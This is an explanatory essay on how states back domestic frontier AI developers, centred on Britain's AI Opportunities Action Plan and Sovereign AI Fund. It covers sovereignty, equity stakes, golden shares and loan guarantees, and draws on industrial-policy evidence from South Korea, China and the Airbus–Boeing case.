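# National AI champions: how states back domestic frontier developers, and the British case

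## What is a national AI champion?

A national champion is a domestic company that the state deliberately helps to become or stay a leader in an industry it considers vital. On 13 January 2025 the British government adopted the aim of having national champions in artificial intelligence. The aim comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report that ministers had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Clifford wrote that Britain should have "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". The AI stack consists of the layers that AI depends on: energy, chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications.

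Clifford gave two reasons. Britain would gain economically as AI advanced, and it would have influence over the values, safety and governance of future systems. Both reasons relied on a forecast about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable in the world at a given date. Developers used 10,000 times more computing power to train them in 2024 than in 2019. Clifford expected similar growth by 2029, and thought AI could by then dominate economic performance and national security. If he was right, a country with no stake in the leading companies would have little say in how their systems behave. If progress slowed instead, the data centres and trained people would still be useful, which is why he called this an asymmetric bet.

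He did not think private investors would make that bet for Britain, because the leading firms were too far ahead for the market alone to fund a new challenger in the next two or three years. He wanted something closer to Japan's MITI, the ministry that steered the country's post-war industry, or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The state would get a share of the gains and influence over governance in exchange for its help, but he did not specify exactly what a company would have to concede.

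The UK government accepted the recommendation the same day and promised a new team to support "national champions at the frontier of AI". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) that the team would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid vaccines. The reasons have changed little since. Kendall (2026) opened the resulting investment fund in April 2026 and spoke in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* of greater control over the technology and greater benefits from it. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, used the phrase "strategic national champions" in a UK government press release. A later chancellor, John Healey, repeated the commitment to British AI firms in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix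 public services*.

### What counts as a champion

A state has a champion policy when its officials choose a particular company to support. Most help for industry doesn't work this way, since any firm that qualifies can claim a research tax credit, hire from a state training scheme or use a faster planning process for data centres. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) makes a similar distinction. It lists state aid, encouragement of domestic mergers and opposition to foreign takeovers as ways to create or protect a champion, and treats these as separable from industrial policy in general. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an open scheme with only one plausible applicant is effectively a champion policy.

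A state laboratory differs from a national champion because it does not need to win customers. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, employs researchers but does not compete in the market for models. State ownership does not by itself disqualify a firm. Brazil set up Embraer as a government-owned company in 1969, but it differed from a laboratory because it sold aircraft. The government supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994.

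Attracting foreign firms is a third policy that people often describe as backing national champions. According to the OECD background paper, Mexico built its car industry by letting foreign manufacturers run plants there if they met strict domestic content rules. Cars became the country's top export, but the companies were still foreign. Britain both backs domestic firms and tries to attract foreign ones through the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund of up to £500 million. The House of Lords Library (2026) lists three objectives for the unit: investing in potential champions, building shared assets such as data and computing power, and making Britain the "partner of choice" for frontier companies, many of them American. Of these, only investing in potential champions is champion policy in the strict sense.

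It is also not obvious which companies count as domestic. When Siemens and the French firm Alstom planned a merger, Austria's competition authority, the BWB, pointed out that about 70% of Siemens, the "German" champion, was not German-owned. Clifford counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reports that the Sovereign AI Fund's first investments include Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that came out of DeepMind. For access and influence, the nationality of the shareholders probably matters less than who can order the company to move, to sell itself or to stop serving a customer. By that test DeepMind is American, although it has a large office in London.

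### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company or body that trains frontier models, rather than one that adapts or uses them. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, code and images and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the network's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips and produces a model that has wide knowledge but is an unreliable assistant.

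Further training turns that model into a product. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people or other models rate highly, and give it maths or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They also train it in what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. This training is where people most concretely decide an AI system's "values", so the influence Clifford hopes for would have to be exercised here.

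In deployment, the developer runs the finished model for users, a process engineers call inference. Developers of the leading models mostly keep the parameters on servers they own or rent and sell access over the internet, so they can alter or withdraw a model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and alter. A company that trains an open-weight model further on radiology reports, for example, can make something useful for a small fraction of what the original model cost, but it still depends on another developer for the next generation of the model.

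Every stage uses compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI models. Developers also need data. Clifford thought data missing from current models' training sets was particularly valuable, which is one reason Britain's offer to companies includes public datasets. The most skilled people are scarce, and Clifford's plan has Britain competing for a larger share of the world's best 1,000 AI researchers.

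Capital may be the hardest of these to find. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, put the cost of training an advanced model above £1 billion. At that price, the whole Sovereign AI Fund would pay for about half of one model. The House of Lords Library cites an April 2026 *Forbes* list of 50 promising private AI companies, which had raised $305.6 billion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for $242.6 billion of that.

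### Leading in one layer, depending in others

Each layer of the stack is a separate industry. Chip design takes engineers and intellectual property. Chip fabrication takes factories that very few companies know how to run, and pretraining takes far more money and electricity than an applications company ever needs. Firms in one layer buy from firms in the next across borders, so a country can excel in one layer and import the rest.

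Britain does roughly that. At a workshop that ai@cam held in July 2025, people from universities, industry, civil society and policy rated the country strong in research and chip design (the main example is the Cambridge company Arm). They rated it weak in fabrication, compute, energy capacity and foundation models, which are general models that others build on. These are opinions from one workshop, though few would dispute those about fabrication and foundation models.

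Nearly every other country is in a similar position. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 33 countries, built by a handful of cloud companies and using chips that come almost entirely from one maker. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says that advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain under US control or of US origin even where a local company builds and operates the data centre. This most affects the middle powers, which are technologically advanced states other than the United States and China, such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They could plausibly control some of these layers, but not all.

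Clifford never ranked the "critical" layers. His chapter on champions covers companies at the frontier of AI capabilities, as well as AI for science and robotics. In a debate on 10 March 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the government where in the stack it was aiming for control or leadership (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The answer matters because a chip designer and a frontier developer could both be national champions, but they would be of very different use to Britain if an ally cut off access to its models.

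### Four meanings of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to keep using and governing AI on its own terms when foreign firms or governments object. Ministers have used the term more loosely. Kendall (2025) told Onwurah's committee that sovereign capability was about Britain having what it needs to become a global leader in AI, which describes success more than control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came closer to the first meaning in February 2026, in evidence quoted by the House of Lords Library, when he defined sovereignty as "strategic leverage" sufficient to ensure continued access to critical inputs.

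Onwurah complained in the March debate that the Action Plan uses "sovereign AI" and "sovereign compute" without defining either. She was right about sovereign AI, but Clifford did define sovereign compute, as capacity that the public sector owns or allocates. He distinguished it from domestic compute (in Britain but in private hands) and international compute (reached through agreements with partners).

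Much of the confusion comes from treating four separate questions about a data centre or a model as one: where the equipment is, who owns it, who can switch it off, and who could build a replacement.

The location of AI compute matters legally. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who made the first attempt to map the world's AI chips in public clouds, started from the idea that a state is better placed to impose its rules on AI systems if it hosts the compute. Britain does respectably on this measure, with around 4% of the world's AI compute according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

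*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by the same Oxford group, separates compute sovereignty into the territory where the compute sits, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre and the nationality of the chip supplier. These can differ for a single data centre. One in Wales might belong to a Seattle company and run on chips from a Californian supplier.

The University of Oxford researchers estimate that Britain has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world's AI compute, roughly a fortieth of what it hosts. The share is this small because a cloud company operates its machines through software called the control plane. If the company or its government restricted access, servers on British soil could become unusable. In the March debate, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed defining sovereign technology as technology a foreign power could not switch off.

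There are partial precedents for a cutoff of American digital services. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself. In June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, and OpenAI faced similar restrictions. The companies have since made all the models available. Some analysts, including Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy, remain highly sceptical that Washington would deliberately cut off digital services to Europe or Britain. The June restrictions make that scepticism harder to defend for frontier models, even if they arose from concern about the models' capabilities rather than a dispute with an ally.

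Vendors now sell "sovereign" clouds as a remedy. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that the big American firms' products often change how a customer depends on them without removing the dependence. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that this promise amounts to an admission that the companies could receive such an order.

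If a government holds a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers, no foreign company can withdraw it. But AI moves so fast that the copy will be out of date within a year or so, and if nobody in the country knows how to pretrain a successor, the government must wait for another release. ai@cam draws a comparison with the pandemic, when having a vaccine manufacturer at home, AstraZeneca, gave Britain some resilience as other countries restricted exports.

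A national champion helps mainly with ownership and replacement. It protects less against being cut off than its supporters tend to suggest, because a British developer that rents an American cloud could lose its compute as quickly as anyone else. A foreign company's new data centre in Britain changes only where the computing happens. These are all matters of degree, and Meinhardt and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a capacity to make independent decisions that is compatible with many degrees of interdependence.

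### From a grant to state ownership

The state's tie to a company can be loose or close. In rough order of how much control the public side takes, the main arrangements are:

- **Grant:** the state gives money, or time on a public supercomputer, and takes no ownership.
- **Purchase contract:** the state becomes a customer, sometimes before the product exists, as with Britain's commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware that reaches a set performance benchmark.
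- **Minority stake:** the state buys some of the shares and leaves private owners in control.
- **Joint venture:** the state and a company set up a new business together and divide its costs and profits.
- **Consortium:** several firms, universities or governments pool money and staff; the Oxford researchers propose one among middle powers, citing Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as models.
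- **Public laboratory:** the state employs the researchers and decides what happens to their results.
- **State ownership:** the state owns a company that sells to customers, as Brazil did with Embraer until 1994.

A national AI champion is a company with customers, so a public laboratory like CERN would not be one even if it trained a frontier model. A consortium could produce a champion if it became such a company, as Airbus did.

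The aims of sovereignty, competition and safety bear on which of these arrangements to choose, and on whether to back a domestic frontier developer at all. Sovereignty here means still having capable AI even if a foreign government or supplier wants to deny it to Britain. Competition matters because public money for one company affects its rivals, potential entrants and the prices customers pay. On safety, Clifford hopes for influence over how AI systems behave, but another well-funded developer could add to the pressure on all developers to move quickly. An arrangement that serves one aim can work against another. For instance, a controlling public stake would make it easier for ministers to keep a developer in Britain, but it would also make the state part-owner of a company whose models its own institute has to test.

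## What can a state give a champion, and what can it ask in return?

A state can give a company money, scarce inputs such as compute and data, orders for its products, or easier rules. The best choice depends largely on what the company lacks. A frontier developer with no revenue can't repay a loan, and a chip designer with a full order book probably doesn't need a grant. These kinds of support also differ in who loses if the company fails and in how much ministers can reasonably demand in exchange.

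### Equity, loans and guarantees

With equity, the state buys newly issued shares and the company never has to repay the money. This suits a developer that will spend heavily for years before it earns much. If the company fails, taxpayers lose their stake, often before later investors lose theirs, because those investors commonly negotiate the right to be repaid first.

An equity stake gives taxpayers a share of the gain if the company succeeds. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a commentary by the law firm Travers Smith, links this to the economist Mariana Mazzucato's reasoning that the growth of a few very successful companies repays the state for the risk it took across many. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.87 billion, or about $20.47 each, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a stock market filing. A year later Intel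 (2026) sold new shares at $95, a price that would make the full government holding worth about $41 billion. But Intel was already a huge listed company, and a fund that buys into start-ups should expect most of them to return little. Selling a stake can also be awkward, since other investors may read a government's sale as a warning.

A loan costs taxpayers less if the company repays it with interest. It works better for a data centre with signed customers than for a research company, since the lender can seize the building and the chips. AI chips are poor collateral, though, because they lose value as better ones arrive. With a guarantee, the state promises to cover a private lender's losses. Suppose it guarantees 80% of a £100 million loan, the borrower fails, and the lender recovers £30 million by selling the chips. The state then pays £56 million of the remaining £70 million. Guarantees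 look free when ministers announce them, so it is easy to issue too many.

### Compute, data, visas and power

A compute grant spares a company the cost of renting chips. Britain offers up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). That equals 1,000 chips running for about six weeks, which is probably enough to test a new design or train a specialised model. A pretraining run on 20,000 chips for two months would use almost 29 million GPU hours. If the company fails, the state has lost the computing time but still has the supercomputer, and much of the loss falls on the researchers who would otherwise have used it. A company that succeeds may build its work around free chips and then find that it can't afford as many from a commercial cloud.

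Public data can give a company something that its richer rivals lack. If the company fails, the Treasury loses little, but the people in the records bear a privacy risk, and nobody can reliably remove their data from a model once a developer has trained on it. ai@cam warns against overseas suppliers becoming the main beneficiaries of publicly funded assets such as NHS data. A licence can restrict what the company does with the records and who may buy the resulting model, but an exclusive licence would shut out every other British firm that could have used the data.

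The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists fast visas among the British fund's benefits. They address the shortage of skilled researchers and cost the state almost nothing. The recruit takes more of a risk than the state does, particularly if the right to stay depends on one employer. A better-paying American laboratory in London may also hire that person a year later.

Help with planning and energy matters most to companies that build data centres. According to ai@cam, Britain has the highest energy costs in Europe for AI training infrastructure. Quick planning decisions cost the Treasury little, but taxpayers or other customers usually pay for discounted power. If the company fails, the building and its grid connection remain for the next tenant, which may well be foreign. ai@cam stresses the risk that data centres will take grid capacity that other essential infrastructure needs.

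### Research contracts and purchases

A research contract pays a company for research with an uncertain result. It helps before the company has anything to sell, and the state bears the loss if the research produces nothing useful. In ordinary procurement, a public body buys a product that already works. The supplier bears the cost of failing to deliver, but a hospital that has organised its work around the product also suffers if the supplier goes bankrupt.

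An advance market commitment falls between these two. The state promises to buy a product that meets a set standard before the product exists, so the developer knows it will have a buyer if it succeeds. Investors fund the attempt and bear the loss if it fails, so taxpayers pay only for success. The commitment works only if the standard is well chosen. If officials set it too low, they must buy hardware that nobody else wants. If they base it on today's models, a company may build hardware that meets the standard but no longer suits the latest AI. The promise also has to survive a change of government, so a signed contract is worth much more to investors than a minister's announcement.

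Purchases often help a young firm more than grants of the same size. Both cover the firm's costs for a while, but a purchase also provides a reference customer, revenue to show investors, and users who complain when the product doesn't work. ai@cam argues that AI capabilities cannot be "banked" for later because they improve through use. Its example is Tract, a British AI platform that closed after two years, whose founders called the home market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". Founders have a reason to blame the market, but a grant would not have brought Tract customers.

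The best evidence on how a state should word its contracts comes from a comparison of two kinds of award that the US Air Force made to small firms. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified the product it wanted, and in open ones firms proposed their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology, while conventional awards had no positive effect on either. Better applicants don't seem to explain the difference, because openness still appeared to matter among firms that had applied to both kinds, and in a comparison with two other reformed programmes that drew similar firms but kept narrow topics. The study covered research awards, so it doesn't directly show whether purchases work better than grants, but it suggests that a state can waste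 money by specifying too much.

Purchases work badly when the state is the only plausible customer, or when a trial never leads to a full order. They can also harm public services if ministers make them take a worse product because the supplier is British. And they are too small to fund frontier training. Britain opened an £80 million procurement round in April 2026 with contracts of up to £5 million, according to Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives. A company would need about 200 contracts of the maximum size to cover one £1 billion training run, and it would need to have the model already to win most of them.

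### Easier rules and barriers to takeover

Lighter regulation saves a company time and legal costs, for example by letting it try a medical product on patients under supervision before full approval. The public bears the loss if the product does harm. A company that has grown under an exemption may also struggle to sell in countries that don't grant one, which defeats the purpose of a champion meant to compete globally.

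Limits on foreign takeover deal with the opposite problem, a company that succeeds and then leaves. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, for example, British ministers can block a sale or attach conditions to it. Shareholders bear the cost, because fewer bidders mean a lower price. Investors know this before they put money in, so a strict takeover regime can make it harder for the next champion to raise capital. And if a company wanted to sell because it was running out of cash, it will still need money after ministers block the sale.

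### What happens to a £10 million stake

Owning shares in a company may not give a state any control over it, and the state's percentage can shrink even if it sells nothing. Suppose the state invests £10 million in a company worth £100 million after the investment, so that it owns 10%. The company later raises £100 million and then £1 billion by issuing new shares, and each time the new investors get a fifth of the company. This dilution reduces the state's stake to 8% and then to 6.4%.

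| Event | Company's value afterwards | State's share | Value of state's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| State invests £10 million | £100 million | 10% | £10 million |
| Company raises £100 million | £500 million | 8% | £40 million |
| Company raises £1 billion | £5 billion | 6.4% | £320 million |

The state's stake is worth 32 times what it paid, but gives it almost no control over the company. Under British company law, a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block a change to the company's constitution, and more than half to choose the directors. The state's share of the votes may also be smaller than its share of the company if the founders hold special shares. If they own 30% of the company through shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the state casts about 1.7% of the votes. Start-up investors also commonly sign a drag-along clause, which obliges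 them to sell if a majority accepts an offer. The state could therefore be forced to sell to the foreign buyer it had hoped to keep out.

The state could keep its 10% stake by buying a tenth of every new share issue, which would cost £10 million in the second round and £100 million in the third. Those purchases would spend more than a fifth of a £500 million fund on a single company.

Real valuations are often less favourable than in this example. The British fund joined a round of more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile in November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the company's value at over £5 billion, so £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of it. Wraight (2026) reported in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* that the defence start-up Agon raised $70 million the same month at a valuation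 of $450 million. The size of the state's investment is undisclosed, but £10 million would have bought roughly 3%.

### Golden shares

A state that wants control therefore needs something other than ordinary votes, such as a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, including a sale to a foreign buyer. European governments kept many golden shares when they privatised companies in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018).

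The British government still has a golden share in Rolls-Royce, which makes reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines. Rolls-Royce's 2024 annual report summarises the terms. The £1 share carries no vote or dividend, but the company needs the government's consent to dispose of a material part of its nuclear propulsion business, or of the group's assets as a whole. No individual foreign shareholder may control more than 15% of the votes, and the company can't change that limit or its rules on directors' nationality without the government's agreement. The government can give up the share for £1 at any time.

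Golden shares were once more common in Britain. In July 2003, ministers told Parliament that they held special shares in 25 companies (Hansard, 2003). They were answering a question about a defeat two months earlier, when the European Court of Justice ruled that the golden share in BAA, the airports company, breached the free movement of capital (*The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules*, 2003). Like the Rolls-Royce share, the BAA share had a 15% cap on voting shares, and it also let the government veto the sale of an airport. Britain has since left the EU, which removes that particular obstacle.

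When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a golden share, in the form of one preferred share, and the right to appoint a director. The decisions it can veto include closing plants, moving the headquarters and transferring production or jobs abroad, according to PublicSource. The company needs written consent from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times, according to S&P Global (2025).

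The government used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan under pressure (Paoli, 2025). The White House credited the reversal to the threat of a veto alone (Transport Topics, 2025). In November, Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the company's board (Trump, 2025).

The US government committed $8.87 billion to Intel and got no board seat. It must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as proposals that would damage the company's relationship with the government. It got far more control over US Steel without investing anything, because Nippon needed its approval for the takeover. How much control a state gets seems to depend less on how much it invests than on how badly the company needs its consent when they negotiate. A promising AI start-up with several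 venture funds competing to invest is unlikely to give the state a veto in return for £10 million.

Golden shares have two further weaknesses for AI. A veto over a sale can't stop a foreign company from hiring the research team, which may be most of what it wanted. And as Granite City suggests, ministers may justify a veto on national security grounds and then use it to protect jobs in a particular town.

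### Other conditions

A board seat gives the state early warning of a sale or a cash shortage. It gives less control than it appears to, because a British director has a legal duty to the company and can't simply follow a minister's instructions.

States often want a company to stay. Bristows, another law firm, notes that national investment funds frequently ask for commitments to keep research and development in the country. This is a better condition than requiring a company to keep its headquarters there, which it can satisfy with a registered office and a few staff. The Intel agreement instead allows the company to sell its chip-making business but attaches a financial penalty. If Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy up to another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, which would dilute other shareholders.

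Israel likewise charges companies for moving state-funded know-how abroad. Start-ups repay grants from the Israel Innovation Authority only if the funded project earns revenue, through royalties of 3% to 5% a year until the state has its money back with interest. A company that wants to transfer the know-how abroad needs permission, and must then repay up to six times the grant plus interest. The cap falls to three times if the buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. A company with a £2 million grant would therefore owe at most £12 million plus interest, or £6 million plus interest if the jobs stayed. That is little compared with the sale price of a successful AI company, and the median repayment between 2005 and 2024 was under 1.5 times the grant. The charge recovers public money but probably prevents few sales.

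A guarantee of supply in a crisis may be the most valuable condition for AI sovereignty. A useful clause would require the company to give public services priority on its servers and to keep an up-to-date copy of the model with a third party, who would release it if the company stopped serving the state. The state would also need chips to run the copy. For safety, ministers could require the company to let government testers examine its models before release and to meet security standards strict enough to stop a rival state from stealing the models' parameters. Meeting those standards is expensive, so a small company may need extra money.

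All of these should be binding. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia are not binding, and ai@cam points out that this leaves the government with little recourse if a company fails to deliver. Renegotiation can remove even binding terms. The August 2025 deal removed profit-sharing and claw-back provisions from Intel's earlier grants, according to GovCon Wire. It also released the company from most of the obligations in its grant agreement.

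### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Economists call activity that happens only because of public support "additionality". If a state gives £1 million each to ten projects and seven would have gone ahead anyway, it has paid £10 million for three projects, or about £3.3 million each. Officials can rarely tell which three, and every applicant has a reason to say it couldn't go ahead without the money.

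The US government's stake in Intel has been very profitable for taxpayers, but the deal gave Intel little new money and fewer obligations to build anything specific. The government exchanged $8.87 billion in funding for shares. Most of that came from a direct grant award of up to $7.8 billion that it had already agreed in November 2024, and the rest came from an existing programme for secure chip production.

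James Wise, who chairs the British fund, describes its approach in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed* (2026) as backing national priorities "on commercial terms". If a venture-style fund's terms really are commercial, private investors would often have provided the money. Fractile's round included CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, and seems very unlikely to have collapsed without the state. But a fund that invested only where private investors had refused would end up with a lot of bad companies. The case that state support makes a difference is stronger when the state offers things private investors can't, such as time on a public supercomputer or a contract with the NHS.

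### Why support is hard to end

Once a state has publicly backed a company, ending the support looks like admitting failure. The company's staff, suppliers and local MPs will argue for another round of funding, and the officials who chose it have reputations to protect. Firms also become good at winning public money. In a 2021 version of the Air Force study, Howell and colleagues found that conventional awards raised a firm's chance of winning another award from the same programme but had no effect on its technology.

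Frontier AI makes this harder because models go out of date quickly. A government that has paid for one training run will soon hear that it needs another, at several times the cost. If it refuses, most of what it bought becomes obsolete. If it agrees, it faces the same choice a year or so later with more money already spent.

A state can limit the problem by agreeing at the start how its support will end. It can release money in stages as the company reaches published milestones, or require private investors to put up a fixed share of every round, so that support stops when they lose interest. End dates help too. US Steel's promise not to close Granite City expires in June 2027, and its promise for its other plants expires in June 2035. Compute grants are perhaps the easiest to end, because the allocation runs out unless ministers decide to renew it.

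## Did backing national champions work in earlier industries?

Backing national champions has worked in some industries and failed expensively in others. South Korea used state credit in the 1970s to build steel and shipbuilding industries that still export worldwide. Airbus, which began with money from European governments, has delivered more airliners than Boeing in recent years. Britain spent heavily on a computer company and a car company, and neither survived as a British champion. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of recent research, argues that the theoretical case for helping particular industries is strong. The dispute is mostly about the practical questions of whether officials know which industries need help and whether lobbying will decide who gets it.

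### Learning, spillovers and security

In many industries a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, which economists call learning by doing. A newcomer may be unable to compete at first even if it would be among the best producers ten years later. Private investors could cover the early losses in return for the later profits, so this alone doesn't justify public money. The case for state help is stronger if investors can't raise enough capital, or if rivals can learn from the firm's experience without paying for it.

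Juhász and colleagues give the example of French cotton mills during the Napoleonic wars. A blockade kept British competition out, and French firms took up mechanised spinning. Many of the first mills got the layout of the factory floor wrong. Later mills copied what worked, so the whole industry benefited from what the pioneers had learned at their own expense, even though an official judging the first mills one by one would have called them failures.

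These benefits, called spillovers, justify backing a domestic firm only if they stay in the country. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, points out that companies can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one. Knowledge that spreads through personal contact is more likely to stay nearby, as it did in Silicon Valley. In AI, published papers and open-weight models cross borders immediately, but much of the know-how for a large training run probably moves with the people who have done one. Even if a British developer failed, its engineers could start other British companies.

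The argument from security of supply is similar. A country is safer if it depends less on a foreign supplier, but a company choosing where to buy has no reason to count that benefit. On this argument, a champion can be worth backing even if it loses money, as long as it keeps supplying in a crisis and costs less than other ways of insuring against one.

### Krugman's Airbus and Boeing example

Strategic trade theory offers profit as a different reason. Competition normally removes unusually high profits, so a country that subsidises exports mostly gives foreigners cheap goods. But some industries have room for only one or two firms, and those firms can keep charging well above their costs. Brander and Spencer (1985), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed that a subsidy can then make the exporting country richer by winning market share for its own firm.

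Krugman illustrates the idea with two companies, Boeing and Airbus, deciding whether to make a 150-seat aircraft. He assumes that they sell every plane to other countries, so each side cares only about its own company's profit. The market can support only one producer.

| Who produces | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit without subsidy | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
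| Boeing alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Airbus alone | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and commits to production. Without a subsidy, Airbus would lose 5 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Now suppose that before Boeing has committed, European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it produces. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing produces and 110 if it doesn't, so Airbus will enter either way. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by producing, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which taxpayers provided 10, and Europe is 100 better off at America's expense.

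The result depends on Boeing giving way. If Boeing stays in the market out of pride, or because its managers think Airbus will eventually quit, Airbus makes 5 but taxpayers have paid 10, so Europe loses 5. If the American government retaliates with its own subsidy of 10, both firms produce, and Europe and the United States each lose 5. Brander and Spencer also found in their more general model that each exporting country has a reason to subsidise, but that together they would do better if none did.

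Governments also have to know what each firm would earn. Suppose Boeing is more efficient than European officials think, and would earn 5 rather than lose 5 with both firms in the market. It would then have no reason to leave, and Europe would again have paid 10 to get 5. Krugman notes that economists have no reliable models of how firms in such industries behave. He cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in which the best policy changes from an export subsidy to an export tax if the firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities.

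### Does frontier AI fit the example?

A British subsidy is very unlikely to make an American frontier developer leave the market. The European promise of a subsidy works because Boeing hasn't yet invested, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already raised hundreds of times as much as the British fund has to spend.

Several companies are also already at the frontier. Krugman warns that if a market can support four or five firms, competition may remove the excess profits that the state hoped to capture, and the subsidy ends up lowering prices for foreign customers. This may happen in frontier AI, since customers can switch between models fairly easily and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for older capabilities. But excess profits could survive if the cost of training leaves only one or two developers in the market. Nobody knows the payoffs, so any government estimate of them is a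 guess.

Retaliation doesn't always cancel the gain from subsidies. Naked Capitalism's *Lessons from China* (2025) reports that a one-percentage-point increase in subsidy raised Chinese firms' revenue by 1.2%, and by 1.5% once researchers allowed for foreign tariffs, so retaliation removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the benefit. Britain is more exposed to retaliation than China because its developers rely on American chips and cloud services. A small British developer probably wouldn't provoke Washington, but only because it wouldn't take much profit from an American one.

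When two countries each subsidise their own companies, both countries can sometimes end up better off. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) finds this in a model where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, provided that this effect is strong and the two countries' products are different enough. A British company doing something the American developers don't do would fit the second condition better than one making a near-copy of a leading chatbot.

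So the profit-shifting argument is weak for a British frontier developer. Spillovers and security of supply are better reasons to back one, and ministers who rely on them should expect to pay for those benefits rather than make a profit.

### Evidence from South Korea and China

Early studies often found that subsidised industries did worse than others. This is weaker evidence against subsidies than it seems, because governments have good reason to help struggling industries. Juhász and colleagues show with a simple model that a government trying to fix real problems and one rewarding its friends could produce the same pattern. Newer studies try to make better comparisons, and their results are more favourable.

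The best-known case is South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive, which President Park Chung-hee launched in January 1973. His main motive was defence. Richard Nixon had said in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. The government chose six sectors: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It steered bank loans to them at interest rates about five percentage points below normal, cut their taxes and exempted them from import duties. Foreign lenders had doubted such projects, and in 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

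Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturers from 1967 to 1986, with the 1972 gap between them as the baseline. Output grew by over 100% more in the targeted industries than in the others, and labour productivity by over 15% more. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become internationally competitive. Industries that bought their products benefited too. Some of the export gains appeared only after the programme ended, so a review in its third or fourth year could have missed them.

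Lane did not measure what the drive cost, so the study shows that Korea changed its economy but not that the money was well spent. Juhász and colleagues, who include Lane, think the drive was "almost certainly exceptionally effective". They contrast it with steel policies across many countries, which one study linked to weaker exports from steel-using industries in developing countries.

Chinese data provide more evidence on how to divide the money. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) followed medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 and scored how widely each industry's subsidies were spread among its firms. The score is 0 if one firm gets everything and approaches 1 if many firms get similar amounts. They excluded each firm's own subsidy when calculating the score used for that firm, so that a strong firm attracting a lot of support wouldn't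 distort the result. Moving from 0 to 1 was associated with 3.9 percentage points higher productivity. The difference was about three times as large when they gave extra weight to young firms, but no larger when they gave extra weight to big firms.

Their explanation is that two firms left alone will often choose different products to avoid competing. If support draws both into the same market, each has to innovate to get ahead. Juhász and colleagues summarise the study as showing that subsidies work better in industries that are already competitive, but that result wasn't statistically significant for subsidies. The evidence is stronger for spreading money among rivals, which is nearly the opposite of choosing a champion.

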